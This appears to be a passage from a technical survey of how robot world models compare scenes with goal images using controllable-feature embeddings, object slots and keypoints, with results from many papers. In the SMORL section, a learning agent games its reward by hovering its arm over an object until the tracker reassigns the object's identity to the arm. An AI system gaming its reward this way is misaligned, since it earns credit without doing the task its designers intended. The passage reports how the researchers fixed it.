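Sensorimotor World Models compare the whole embedding with the goal. CF-JEPA, by Byrd and colleagues, divides the embedding into 128 numbers (zᶜ) for what the robot controls and 64 (zᵘ) for everything else.

1. One network predicts the next zᶜ from the current zᶜ and the action. Another predicts the next zᵘ without the action.
2. An inverse-dynamics network predicts the action from zᶜ, which trains the encoder to put controllable features there.
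3. A further network tries to predict the action from zᵘ, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
4. LeWorldModel's rule keeps the embedding spread out.

Only the controllable part enters the planning cost, which adds up the distance to the goal over the predicted steps:

C = Σₖ ‖zᶜₖ − zᶜ_goal‖

If the encoder stores the wall video entirely in zᵘ, a difference between the video in the scene and the video in the goal photo adds nothing to the cost.

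The distractors were sliding rectangles that never covered the parts of the scene that mattered for the task. Besides Push-T, the tasks were to move a two-jointed arm into a given pose (Reacher), move a cube with a robot arm (Cube) and go through a door to another room (TwoRoom). Each table cell gives success without rectangles, then with two rectangles.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Models | CF-JEPA |
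|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% → 7% | 66% → 10% | 61% → 48% |
| Push-T | 96% → 1% | 83% → 86% | 78% → 87% |
| Cube | 74% → 42% | 84% → 84% | 81% → 85% |
| TwoRoom | 87% → 33% | 99% → 98% | 95% → 95% |

With two rectangles, splitting the embedding made a clear difference only on Reacher, where the arm is thin and fills little of the image. On the other tasks, action prediction alone was enough. The split mattered more when there were more rectangles. With 64 rectangles on Push-T, CF-JEPA succeeded 57% of the time and Sensorimotor World Models 27%. With 32 rectangles on TwoRoom, CF-JEPA succeeded 82% of the time and Sensorimotor World Models 46%.

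Cube is a poor test of how well a method uses the current camera view. Its actions move the gripper directly to a location, and Byrd and colleagues found that the success rate stayed the same when they hid the whole scene from the camera. In another task, where the robot had to work out its arm's pose from the image, CF-JEPA came within 2 centimetres of the goal in 35% of trials with 16 rectangles, compared with 22% for Sensorimotor World Models. The results varied a lot between the three training runs.

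Without distractors, CF-JEPA scored 25 percentage points lower than LeWorldModel on Reacher and 18 lower on Push-T, but higher on the other two tasks. The distractor-free scores for the two rival methods come from their own papers, so small differences mean little.

The loss may be partly because the rule in step 4 fills both parts of the embedding. Push-T has nothing uncontrollable to put in zᵘ, so some information about the block may end up there, where the planner ignores it. The block's position and angle were easier to recover from zᶜ after training with rectangles, which supports this explanation. The version trained with rectangles also succeeded 87% of the time on clean images, so adding artificial distractors to the recordings may be worthwhile even for an uncluttered scene.

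All three models were trained on images with rectangles, so the results don't show how they would perform with an unfamiliar distractor. Byrd and colleagues don't state whether the goal images contained rectangles. If the goal images had none, the experiment tested clutter only in the scene.

### Agents that collect their own data

Bastankhah and colleagues tested AC-State on recordings from a simple maze in which a distractor, a random number in the observation, influenced the actions. The encoder captured little of the number when its influence was slight, but more as the influence grew.

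They propose letting the agent collect its own data by maximising empowerment, which measures how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about:

E(s₀) = max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

Z is a skill (one of the agent's policies), S⁺ is a state the agent reaches later, and I is the amount of information S⁺ gives about which skill the agent used. If four equally likely skills each move a mug to a different corner, the mug's final position identifies the skill, which is 2 bits of information, while a flickering lamp gives no information about the skill.

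Bastankhah and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve the highest possible empowerment with skills that ignore every feature that it can't affect and that doesn't affect what it controls. Reacting to such features can't widen the range of outcomes. If the agent uses the simplest skills that achieve this empowerment, and the embeddings keep only what helps to identify those skills, the embeddings ignore these features too.

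In three simulated environments, changing a relevant feature altered the embedding at least 1,000 times as much as changing the noise did, even though nothing in training explicitly enforced simplicity. The noise was random numbers or a small patch of random pixels, much simpler than a cluttered kitchen, and the tests didn't use goal photos.

Bastankhah and colleagues distinguish an embedding of the starting state from an embedding of the outcome. The outcome embedding suits goals because it treats two states alike when the same behaviour leads to both. However, the experiments in the three environments didn't test this advantage, because they used an existing algorithm, METRA, that handles starting states and outcomes symmetrically. An outcome embedding would still keep the book if the robot can move it, as AC-State does. Maximising empowerment also requires a robot that can practise freely,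 so it doesn't help someone who has only a fixed set of recordings.

### What to record, and how to notice a missing object

In fixed recordings, the people or programs choosing the actions should ignore the distractors. Random actions always meet this condition, but they may not take the agent everywhere. In a maze where some actions sent the agent back to the start, random movement covered no more than a quarter of the maze. AC-State reached all 68 positions by steering the agent towards places it had rarely visited.

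The robot also needs to move every object that might matter in a goal photo. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pushing task with several small objects that the pusher seldom touched. LeWorldModel succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. Its embedding left out the objects and even the pusher, because ignoring them barely increased the prediction error.

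Adding action prediction raised average success to 35%, mostly on trials where the pusher itself only had to reach a zone. On the harder pushing trials, success rose from almost zero to 16%, while a program with access to the true positions solved all of those trials. Shuffling the actions so that they no longer matched the frames eliminated the benefit.

Doubling the size of the objects wasn't enough to make the original model work, but making them lighter and the pusher larger and faster raised its success rate to 53%. So it helps to record more contact and larger movements than ordinary use of the robot would produce.

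Several checks can reveal a missing object before the robot fails:

1. Train a small network to read each object's position from the frozen embedding, and compare its error with that of always guessing the average position. In the pushing task, LeWorldModel's error for the pusher was 163 pixels, and guessing gave about 165. Action prediction reduced it to 8.5. Each object needs its own score, because a good result for the robot's arm can hide the loss of the mug.
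2. Move only the mug in the goal photo and measure how much the latent distance changes. As Hu and colleagues found, a position can be easy to read from an embedding yet barely affect distances.
3. Feed different actions into the world model from the same starting view. Strohm and colleagues divided the variance of the predicted embeddings by their average squared movement from the start. All the models they trained with a ratio below about 0.05 failed to plan. A higher ratio didn't guarantee success, and it can't show that a particular object is present.

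If the encoder leaves out an object, the first remedy is to record more contact with it. If sensors can measure the object's position during training, the encoder can learn directly from those measurements. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) reports that aligning embeddings with measured physical states improved planning on four tasks, compared with action prediction alone.

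## With several objects: dividing the goal image into slots

If the robot can move both the mug and the book, an encoder that learns from recorded actions represents both, and removing the book from a single embedding afterwards is hard. A slot encoder represents the image as a fixed number of vectors, ideally one per object, so ignoring the book can be as simple as leaving its vector out of a sum.

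### How slots divide an image

Most slot encoders use slot attention, a procedure from 2020 that needs no labelled objects. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) applies it to video as follows.

1. A network turns the frame into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location in the image.
2. Each slot starts as a different vector, which the encoder learned in training.
3. The slots compete for every location. The share of location l that goes to slot n is

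Aₙₗ = exp(qₙ·kₗ / √D) / Σₘ exp(qₘ·kₗ / √D)

Here qₙ comes from the slot, kₗ comes from the features at the location, D is the dimension of these vectors, and the sum runs over all the slots. The shares at one location add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

4. The program averages the features for each slot, weighted by the slot's shares, and a small network uses this average to update the slot.
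5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the updated slots. The first frame gets three rounds. Later frames get one, because they start from the slots of the frame before.

Suppose an image has four locations, two showing a red mug (feature value +1) and two showing a blue book (−1). Slot 1 starts at 0.2 and slot 2 at −0.2. The score inside the exponential is 5 × slot × feature, and the average directly replaces the slot. In the first round, slot 1 gets 88% of each mug location and 12% of each book location, so its value becomes 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. In the second round, it gets more than 99.9% of each mug location, and its value rises to 0.999. Slot 2 moves to the book in the same way. If both slots had started at the same value, they would have had equal shares in every round and never separated.

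To train the encoder, a decoder draws a picture and a mask from each slot, combines the pictures, and compares the result with the original frame. Like an autoencoder, this encoder has to store the wallpaper, but it can use a separate slot for it. Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* that the original method struggles with complex real images. Newer encoders therefore start from a frozen network such as DINOv2 and reconstruct its features instead of the pixels.

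### Matching the goal's slots to the scene's

The same encoder turns the goal photo into a second set of slots. A planner has to match the slots across the two sets before it can compare them.

Suppose a world model predicts three objects at positions 2, 9 and 5, and the goal's slots give 9, 2 and 5. Comparing them in the order listed gives

(2 − 9)² + (9 − 2)² + (5 − 5)² = 49 + 49 + 0 = 98

If the encoder has only listed the same objects in a different order, the goal is already met. Pairing the first predicted slot with the second goal slot, and the second with the first, gives the correct distance of 0. Three slots allow six pairings and ten allow more than three million, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the pairing with the smallest total distance without trying them all.

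The pairing with the lowest total isn't always the right one. Suppose the first predicted slot and the first goal slot both represent the mug. Then the mug and the book have traded places, so 98 was the correct answer, and matching by position alone would hide the failure.

Slots record appearance as well as position, but this helps only if appearance has enough weight in the comparison. If the mug and the book differ by 5 in appearance, pairing each object with itself gives a total squared difference of 98, while pairing the mug with the book gives 5² + 5² = 50, so the algorithm picks the wrong pairing. It is safer to match objects by appearance and then measure the distance between their positions.

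### Who decides which slot to drop

Suppose the first two objects are in place and the third is a book, which someone has moved from 5 to 8. The matched distance is 0 + 0 + 9 = 9. Dropping the book's slot brings it down to 0. In general, the planner can give each slot a weight:

J = Σₖ wₖ ‖ẑₖ − z_match(k)‖²

where ẑₖ is a predicted slot and z_match(k) is its partner in the goal. A weight of 1 keeps an object and 0 drops it. These are the weights from the mug scene, which a designer can now set for each object in a photograph.

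Slot attention doesn't label the vectors, so the weights must come from another source, such as a person who labels a few images. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, wanted their reward to ignore the robot's arm. They spent five minutes labelling the objects of interest in 20 images, then trained a small classifier to filter out everything else. The same approach could remove a book, as long as the book never matters in another task.

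A written instruction can be used to choose which objects to keep for each task. *STORM* (2026) describes software that extracts the nouns from an instruction, always adds "robot arm", and uses the resulting list to guide the slots. For "put the mug beside the book", this would keep both the mug and the book, which is correct because the mug's target position depends on the book. But it would also keep the book for "take the mug off the book", where the book's final position may not matter.

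Dropping slots doesn't remove the effects of lighting changes. If someone turns off the lamp, the mug gets darker too, and that change can end up in the mug's slot.

### One object at a time

*Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) introduced SMORL, an agent that works toward the goal one object at a time instead of comparing whole scenes. Its encoder, which predates slot attention, gives each object separate numbers for what it looks like and where it is.

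Like RIG, SMORL practises on imagined goals, but each goal involves a single object. The program picks an object from the first frame and samples a new position for it. To compute the reward, it finds the object in the current view that looks most like the goal object and takes the negative distance between their positions. If nothing looks similar enough, the agent gets a fixed penalty.

At test time, the encoder splits the goal image into objects. The agent works on one object for a fixed number of steps, then moves to the next one that isn't in place. It continues until every object matches the goal image or time runs out.

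Zadaianchuk and colleagues had first relied on the encoder's tracking to identify objects. The agent learned to hold its arm exactly above an object until the tracker transferred the object's identity to the arm. It could then collect the reward by moving only the arm to the target. Matching objects by appearance prevented this.

The tests used a simulated arm that pushed pucks around a table. Given exact positions instead of images, a standard agent could rearrange two pucks but failed to rearrange any when there were three or four. SMORL still made progress with four. Given images of one or two pucks that started in random positions, SMORL left them closer to their targets than RIG and Skew-Fit did. When the pucks started in fixed positions, it only matched the better of the two. It still did much worse than an agent that knew the exact positions, perhaps because of hidden objects, noisy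 detections and imperfect matching.

SMORL treats every object it finds in the photo as a sub-goal, so it would also move the book back. It assumes the sub-goals are independent, but placing one puck can push another out of position.

### Several objects at once

Haramati and colleagues wanted an agent that accounts for such interactions. Their encoder describes an image as a set of particles, which serve the same purpose as slots. Each particle has a position, a size, a depth, a transparency and a description of its appearance. The team discards the background particle.

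The agent has two camera views of the table and two of the goal, but it isn't told which particles in these four images show the same cube. The policy handles this with a transformer, a network that updates each vector using a weighted mix of other vectors.

1. The program tags every particle with the camera it came from.
2. The network updates each scene particle using all the other scene particles, including those from the other camera. This is where it can represent one cube blocking another.
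3. It updates the scene particles again using the goal particles.
4. After another round among the scene particles, it combines them into one vector and computes an action.

The order of the particles makes no difference, and the same network can process more objects than it saw in training.

For training without exact positions, the team uses a reward based on the Chamfer distance, a standard way to compare two sets. The program pairs each scene particle with the goal particle that looks most like it and measures the distance between them. It then matches each goal particle to a scene particle in the same way, so an object missing from either set can affect the result. If several scene particles match one goal particle, their errors are averaged first, so together they count once. The reward is the negative of the total, averaged over the cameras.

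This reward has no cut-off for poor matches, unlike SMORL's. A book that appears only in the goal photo would be paired with whatever looks most like it, so the reward needs a filter such as the classifier.

In the tasks, a simulated arm pushed coloured cubes to the positions shown in goal images. With a reward computed from the true positions, the agent succeeded in 96.8% of trials with two cubes and 91.9% with three. An agent that used one embedding per image learned nothing with more than one cube. With the image-based reward, success fell to 76.5% for two cubes and 58.0% for three, compared with 83.8% and 50.9% for SMORL. The particles therefore worked much better as input to a policy than as a measure of distance. Haramati and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy particles and hidden cubes, since with more cubes, at least one is more likely to be out of view.

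Modelling interactions helped when the cubes had to end up next to one another. Given exact positions, the new agent succeeded in 96.3% of these trials and SMORL in 71.6%. From images alone, it still reached 71.0%. The new agent also had a large advantage when the robot had to insert two cubes into a narrow corridor in the right order.

The team then took an agent trained from images on three cubes and varied the number of cubes.

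| Cubes on the table | Trials with every cube in place | Share of cubes in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| 3, as in training | 83.8% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% |

The rate of full success drops quickly because a single misplaced cube makes the trial a failure. Agents trained on only one or two cubes did much worse with extra ones. The team also proves that, for tasks where a similar procedure applies to each object, the error in the network's value estimates grows at most linearly with the number of extra objects, as long as the total is less than twice the number used in training.

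In another test, the goal photo showed up to three cubes of different colours, while the table held four of each colour. The agent gathered the cubes of each colour around that colour's goal position, even with 12 cubes on the table. It could also ignore cubes in the goal photo that were missing from the table and place the rest correctly. This directly tests a distractor in the goal image, but the team shows the result in videos and gives no success rate.

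### Planning by gradient in slot space

Slot-MPC, the planner by Spieler and colleagues, compares predicted slots directly with the slots of a goal photo. It uses four slots of 128 numbers each, or 512 in total, while DINO-WM uses 75,264.

1. A policy that has learned to copy expert demonstrations proposes the next 8 or 15 actions.
2. The world model predicts the slots that would result.
3. The Hungarian algorithm pairs them with the goal's slots, and the planner adds up the squared distances to get the cost J.
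4. The planner calculates how J would change with a small change in each action and adjusts the actions to lower it: a ← a − η∇J. Here ∇J is the gradient, which collects those rates of change, and η is the step size.
5. After three adjustments, the robot carries out the first action and plans again.

The tests used four simulated tasks: pressing a button, pulling a lever, stacking two blocks and putting a square nut on a rod. Each goal photo showed the finished task. The table gives success over 50 trials.

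| Method | Button | Lever | Stack | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Slot-MPC's starting policy, without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Same system, one embedding instead of slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Policy copying demonstrations, given the goal photo | 54% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | 64% | 56% | 30% | 0% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slots clearly helped on the two harder tasks, where replacing them with one embedding cut success from 42% to 20% and from 22% to 4%. The comparison with the goal photo contributed much less than the slots did. Without planning, success was the same on the first two tasks and two or three trials lower on the others, which could be chance. With no starting policy, the planner never stacked the blocks or placed the nut.

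DINO-WM's scores of zero overstate the benefit of slots. It had no expert demonstrations to start its search, and the team withheld its usual readings of the robot's position. With goals only 25 steps away, it reached 56% of goals on the button task and 10% on the lever task, compared with 80% and 86% for Slot-MPC. Slot-MPC also took about 0.4 seconds per planning step, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM.

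### Learning slots and predictions together

Slot-MPC trains its encoder to redraw images before it trains the world model. Donninelli and Panizon (2026), in *GOLeWM*, train both together and redraw nothing. GOLeWM extends LeWorldModel with two kinds of prediction:

- One network combines the slots into an embedding of the whole scene and predicts the next one. LeWorldModel's rule keeps these embeddings spread out.
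- Another network predicts how each slot will change. The planner uses these predictions and compares the result with the goal's slots.

GOLeWM compares slots by index, the first with the first and so on, without any matching. This requires each slot to hold the same object in every image, so the encoder starts from the same vectors each time. An additional loss takes the average visual features of each slot's region and pulls together those with the same index while pushing apart those with different indices.

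Donninelli and Panizon trained three models for each of the four tasks from the LeWorldModel tests and ran 300 trials per model. The scores for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM come from earlier publications that used the same test settings.

| Method | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 67.3% | 79.8% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
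| Slots trained by redrawing images | 99.8% | 84.7% | 81.0% | 63.9% | 82.3% |
| GOLeWM, comparing the whole-scene embedding | 89.8% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| GOLeWM, comparing slots | 99.8% | 83.6% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 92.9% |

The last two rows use the same trained models, so the gain of almost 10 points comes from predicting and comparing slots instead of one embedding. Most of the gain is on Cube, where the robot has to move a small object. Slots alone weren't enough, because the version that learned by redrawing images did badly on Cube.

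In one Push-T model, the slots for the pusher and the block accounted for 95.9% of the variation in the slot vectors, and the background slot for less than 0.01%. So the background hardly affects the distance, even though its slot is included. But the background was always the same in these recordings. A book that moved during training could get a slot that varied a lot, and that slot would affect the distance the planner uses.

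The slots were also less separate than their masks suggest. A simple readout from the pusher's slot predicted the block's position, with a correlation of 0.87 between predicted and true positions. Some of this correlation may arise because the pusher is usually near the block. Still, dropping an object's slot may leave some information about that object in the other slots.

Comparing slots by index is also risky with a new goal photo. An extra object in the photo could take over the slot that normally holds the mug, and the planner would then compare the mug with something else. Donninelli and Panizon tested only goals from recordings of the same task, with a slot count they chose for each task. They suggest adding explicit matching for scenes where the objects vary.

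### Whether better slots give better plans

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, directly tested whether clean slots matter for planning. They saved a slot encoder at several stages of its training and trained the same kind of world model on each version. They scored each version on how well its slots separated the objects and how closely the slots' masks followed the objects' outlines.

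On Push-T, planning success correlated with both scores, at 0.96 and 0.94, though the gains levelled off once the slots were good. The later versions had also trained longer, so other qualities of the encoder may have improved too.

A comparison between two encoders supports the same conclusion. SlotContrast, which gave the pusher and the block their own slots, led to 84.7% success, compared with 74.7% for VideoSAUR, which split objects across slots and mixed them with the background. Each figure is an average over three runs with 50 goals.

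An earlier system had reached similar success despite VideoSAUR's poor slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues traced this to two additions. The system received the pusher's position directly, and during training the world model had to predict slots hidden from it. Together these raised VideoSAUR's success to 85.3%. With good slots, neither was necessary. Without the position readings, hiding slots lowered success, and hiding two reduced SlotContrast's from 84.7% to 34.0%.

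The team then changed the look of the scene without retraining the models. On Push-T, the slot model kept the highest success rate when objects changed colour, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWorldModel's collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three, especially LeWorldModel. All three failed when an object changed shape, which also changes how it moves when pushed.

On Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM both succeeded about as often as normal under every change. LeWorldModel handled new object colours and sizes, but a new floor colour or a 5-degree camera rotation lowered its success rate to near the 48% that random actions achieve.

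The results don't show that slots caused the robustness. The slot model and DINO-WM both use frozen pretrained networks, unlike LeWorldModel. The slot model's network, DINOv3, is also newer than DINO-WM's DINOv2. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features probably account for much of the robustness. A cleaner test would compare the same features with and without slots.

### Added objects on a real robot

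Extra objects are a harder test than new colours. Chapin and colleagues trained policies to copy demonstrations, using different frozen encoders and giving written instructions instead of goal images. On an inexpensive real arm, they ran 10 trials on each of five tasks, such as picking up objects, folding and using a drawer. The success rates below are for three encoders: VideoSAUR after extra training on robot videos; Theia, which combines several vision networks and represents an image as patches; and a standard image network.

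| Condition | VideoSAUR (slots) | Theia (patches) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 72% | 32% | 50% |
| New textures | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| New lighting | 58% | 22% | 32% |
| Added distractors | 24% | 32% | 8% |

The slots helped with textures and lighting, but distractors cut their success by two thirds. Theia's success did not fall, though its 8-point lead with distractors amounts to only four trials. Distractors also hurt VideoSAUR more than Theia in simulation, lowering VideoSAUR's success from 76% to 49% and Theia's from 75% to 65%. Chapin and colleagues suggest that Theia benefits from a component trained to link images with text, which may help the policy ignore irrelevant patches. The slots have no such link to text that could indicate what the objects are.

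Training on robot videos raised VideoSAUR's success rate on the real arm from 60% to 72% under normal conditions, but its success rate with distractors stayed about the same. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) notes that slot encoders are mostly trained on everyday images, which can differ a lot from robot scenes.

Other evidence suggests that slots help more with precision and with comparing objects. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) changed only the encoder of a cube-picking policy. The policy succeeded 55.0% of the time with slots and 32.6% with one vector for the whole image. Slots reduced near misses but not failures to grasp the cube.

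*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) trained slot-based agents with rewards instead of goal images. When the target was always red and up to four other objects were in view, these agents succeeded more often than DreamerV3 at reaching the target (98% compared with 87%) but less often at pushing it (83% compared with 97%). When the robot first had to find the object whose colour differed from the rest, the slot-based agents averaged 75% success over four tasks, compared with 33% for DreamerV3.

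### When a slot doesn't hold exactly one object

A designer fixes the number of slots in advance. If a goal photo contains more objects than slots, some objects have to share a slot. In the Cube experiments of Nazirjonov and colleagues, the robot's arm and its shadow shared one, which did little harm because they move together. Chapin and colleagues found that an added distractor sometimes ended up in a slot that already held something else.

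If the mug and the book share a slot, no choice of slot weights is right. Keeping the shared slot penalises a success if the book has moved, while dropping it hides any error in the mug's position, so a failure can look perfect.

Spare slots often divide up the background. Chapin and colleagues saw slots that covered meaningless pieces of it. If three of four slots hold parts of the wall, a change of lighting is counted three times in the sum, and it is still counted twice if one of those slots is dropped.

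The encoder can also represent the same object differently in the two images. Haramati and colleagues' encoder represented unfamiliar colours as the nearest colour in its training data, so a brown cube became green. Different shading in the goal photo could give the same cube a different colour, and two different cubes could get the same colour. Matching by appearance then pairs the wrong objects.

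Slot encoders can easily miss small objects, and average scores can hide this. On Cube, the slot-quality scores started high because the large arm was easy to separate, while the small cube, the only object that mattered, barely affected them. When Spieler and colleagues compared the slots' masks instead of the slots themselves, the comparison favoured the background and large objects, and success at stacking blocks fell from 42% to 30%. Anyone checking a slot encoder should therefore score the mug's slot separately. If a person can name the mug in advance, a segmentation model can find it more directly.

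## With identifiable objects: describing the goal by keypoints

A keypoint is a tracked point on an object, such as the base of a mug's handle. If a person can name the mug in advance, a few keypoints on it can replace both its slot and the goal photo. The comparison then uses only the keypoints' positions, so it leaves out the wallpaper.

### Placing a mug with two points

*kPAM* (Manuelli, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes goals by keypoints for a robot arm that handles shoes and mugs new to it. Its basic example is standing a mug upright at a chosen spot.

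1. One network finds the mug in an image from a camera that also measures depth.
2. Another network locates two points in 3D, the centre of the mug's base and the centre of its opening. The second point is in mid-air, because a keypoint doesn't have to lie on the object's surface.
3. A solver looks for a rigid motion T, meaning a shift and a rotation, that puts the base at the target:

‖T p_base − p_target‖ = 0

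Among the motions that do this, it prefers those with a low axis cost:

(1 − v_up · v_axis)²

Here v_up points straight up, and v_axis points from the mug's base to its opening after the motion. Both have length 1, so their dot product is 1 for an upright mug, 0 for a mug on its side and −1 for an upside-down mug.

4. The robot grasps the mug and carries out the motion.

Suppose the target is (40, 20, 0), in centimetres along the table's edge, away from the edge and above the table.

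| Placement | Base | Opening | Distance from target | Axis cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright at the target | (40, 20, 0) | (40, 20, 10) | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 |
| Upright, 15 cm away | (25, 20, 0) | (25, 20, 10) | 15 | 0 |
| On its side, 15 cm away | (25, 20, 4) | (35, 20, 4) | √(225 + 16) ≈ 15.5 | (1 − 0)² = 1 |

The first two rows match outcomes A and B of the mug scene, and this comparison ranks them correctly. Neither formula includes the book, the lamp or the mug's colour.

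Most of the mug's shape doesn't affect v_axis either. A mug 15 centimetres tall has its opening at a height of 15 centimetres instead of 10, but v_axis still has length 1 and points the same way. Manuelli and colleagues show that copying the full pose of a reference mug would instead put a larger mug partly inside the table and make a smaller mug's handle miss the rack it should hang on.

The two conditions leave the mug free to turn about its vertical axis, so the handle can point anywhere. If the direction matters, the designer can add a target for a point on the handle. To place the mug 30 centimetres to the right of the book, the designer can compute p_target from a point on the book. Each goal for the mug that fitted the same photograph therefore has its own formula, but a person has to choose between them.

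Colour and background can still mislead the networks that find the points. To train them, the team labelled points on 3D reconstructions of 117 scenes, which took less than four hours and produced over 100,000 training images.

The robot put shoes on a rack in 98 of 100 trials with 20 new shoes. It stood mugs upright on a shelf, within 5 centimetres of the target, in 116 of 118 trials with 40 new mugs. It also hung every regular-sized mug on a rack by its handle, but succeeded only half the time with mugs whose handles were less than 2 centimetres high or wide. Much of the error came from the closing gripper moving the object after the camera had located it. These trials provide good evidence about new shapes and colours but little about clutter, since there was usually only one object on the table.

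### Reading the target points from a photo

In kPAM, a person writes down the target rather than providing a goal photo. *D³Fields* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes the targets from an image.

1. Four depth cameras film the table. The program samples points on the object's surface and gives each one a list of features from DINOv2, which tend to be similar for similar parts of different objects.
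2. For each point j and each pixel i of the goal image, it computes the difference αᵢⱼ between their features.
3. It averages the pixel positions uᵢ, giving the best matches the most weight:

g_j = Σᵢ βᵢⱼ uᵢ, where βᵢⱼ = exp(−s αᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−s αₖⱼ)

A larger s concentrates the weight on fewer pixels.

4. The planner predicts where the points will move, projects them into the view of an imaginary camera, and minimises their squared distance from the targets g_j.

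If the photo shows two similar mugs, the average can fall between them. For example, if pixels 100 and 300 match equally well, the target lands at 200, where there may be no mug. Masks that separate the objects prevent this by limiting the search to one of them.

The goal image can come from a phone, the internet or an image generator. In one example, the robot arranged real fruit to match a sketch, because the features of the drawn banana were close to those of the real one. Wang and colleagues assessed these rearrangement tasks qualitatively, so the examples show that the method can work but not how often it does. The planner compares positions within an image, so a photo from a very different angle could put the targets in the wrong places.

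### Finding points without labels

Labelling points for every new kind of object is slow. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual 3D Keypoints for Control* (Chen, Abbeel and Pathak, 2021) introduced Keypoint3D, which learns keypoints from three cameras without labels. Like time-contrastive training, it relies on several views of the same moment, but it also requires each camera's position.

1. For each keypoint, an encoder for each camera produces a map of where the point probably is and a map of its depth. Averaging over these maps gives one position in 3D.
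2. Training penalises disagreement between cameras. If one camera puts a point at (40, 20, 5) and another at (43, 20, 9), they disagree by √(9 + 16) = 5 centimetres.
3. The program combines the estimates, projects the points back into each view and draws a blurred spot for each. A decoder has to reconstruct the camera image from these spots alone.
4. A further penalty keeps the points apart, so that they don't all settle on the same object.
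5. A policy learns from the points by reinforcement learning, and its training also adjusts the encoders.

The spots are a bottleneck because they can encode positions but not textures. As in RIG, the decoder can memorise a wall that never changes, so the points are most useful on things that move. The encoders still got around the bottleneck by encoding information about the image in the points' relative positions, so Chen and colleagues added random noise to the positions to prevent this.

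Keypoint3D learned better than RAD, a strong method that trains on randomly altered images, on five of eight simulated robot-arm tasks and about as well on the other three. A checkerboard floor made a walking task harder for every method, but Keypoint3D still did better than RAD. Learning the points first and the policy afterwards worked less well than learning them together. Chen and colleagues argue that the best points depend on the task. For example, a robot that has to lift a cup needs points on the handle, while one that has to pour into it needs points on the rim. Keypoint3D uses the reward to learn which points matter.

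A robot can also learn useful points by trying out tools. In *KETO* (Qin, Fang and colleagues, 2019), a simulated robot uses unfamiliar objects to hammer in a nail, push a row of objects or poke something in a tunnel. A network proposes 256 sets of three points: where to hold the tool, which part should touch the target, and a point that sets the direction of the force. A second network scores the sets and picks the best. The robot then attempts the task, and the result becomes a training label for both networks. The networks learned from about 100,000 examples per task.

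The person specifies the goal with two more points, which mark where the tool should make contact and which way the target should move. The planner brings the tool's contact point to the first point and lines up the force with the line between the two, much as kPAM lines up a mug with the vertical. On 600 new tools, KETO succeeded more often than hand-written rules, template matching and a network that chose actions directly. KETO can assign different points to the same tool for hammering and reaching. But the method requires a success signal and many failed attempts, and Qin and colleagues measured success only in simulation.

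### Matching points across a category

A goal such as "handle towards the wall" works for every mug only if the handle keypoint is on the handle of each mug. *KEYGEN* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to achieve this consistency.

1. Pretrained models find the objects named in the task and separate them from the rest of the scene. Depth measurements turn each object into a cloud of 3D points.
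2. A pretrained classifier picks which of 24 rotations brings the object closest to a standard orientation. There is one classifier for each category, such as mugs.
3. With the object in that orientation, a detector computes each keypoint as a weighted average of the cloud's points. Training spreads the keypoints over the surface and makes two partial scans of the same object give matching positions.

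Keypoint 3 might then fall on the handle of every mug, whatever its colour, even though nobody labelled the handles. A policy that copies demonstrations takes the keypoints, the cloud and the gripper's position as input. These inputs describe the current scene and don't specify a goal.

The policies learned each task from 100 demonstrations with a single object. The table shows success with 12 new objects per task, over 240 trials. Objects started in random positions, and their orientations were also random when the task was pouring from a mug or putting away a knife. P3-PO, one of the five rival methods, uses points that a person marked, and 3D Diffuser Actor uses point clouds.

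| Method | Pouring | Knife | Stacking bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 20.0% | 17.9% | 57.9% |
| P3-PO | 24.1% | 35.4% | 42.4% |
| KEYGEN | 56.3% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| KEYGEN without keypoints | 45.0% | 59.2% | 67.5% |
| KEYGEN without separating the objects | 29.6% | 32.5% | 44.2% |

Separating the objects from the scene added 27 to 39 percentage points and the keypoints added 6 to 13, so most of KEYGEN's advantage seems to come from removing the rest of the scene. Keypoints helped less when orientation didn't vary. When only positions were randomized, 3D Diffuser Actor did slightly better than KEYGEN on the knife task, at 82.5% compared with 77.5%.

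On a real robot, KEYGEN succeeded in roughly 75% to 85% of trials with new shoes and cups, about 15 percentage points more than the best competing method. Each task had 30 trials, so chance could explain a gap of that size on either task alone.

### Letting a pretrained model choose the points

Several recent systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to turn an instruction into a keypoint goal. *KUDA* (2025) marks candidate points on the camera image and prompts the model to pick some and give each a target position. For straightening a rope, for example, the targets put one end to the left of the table's centre and the other to the right. The targets are sometimes physically impossible to reach, so the planner treats them as approximate.

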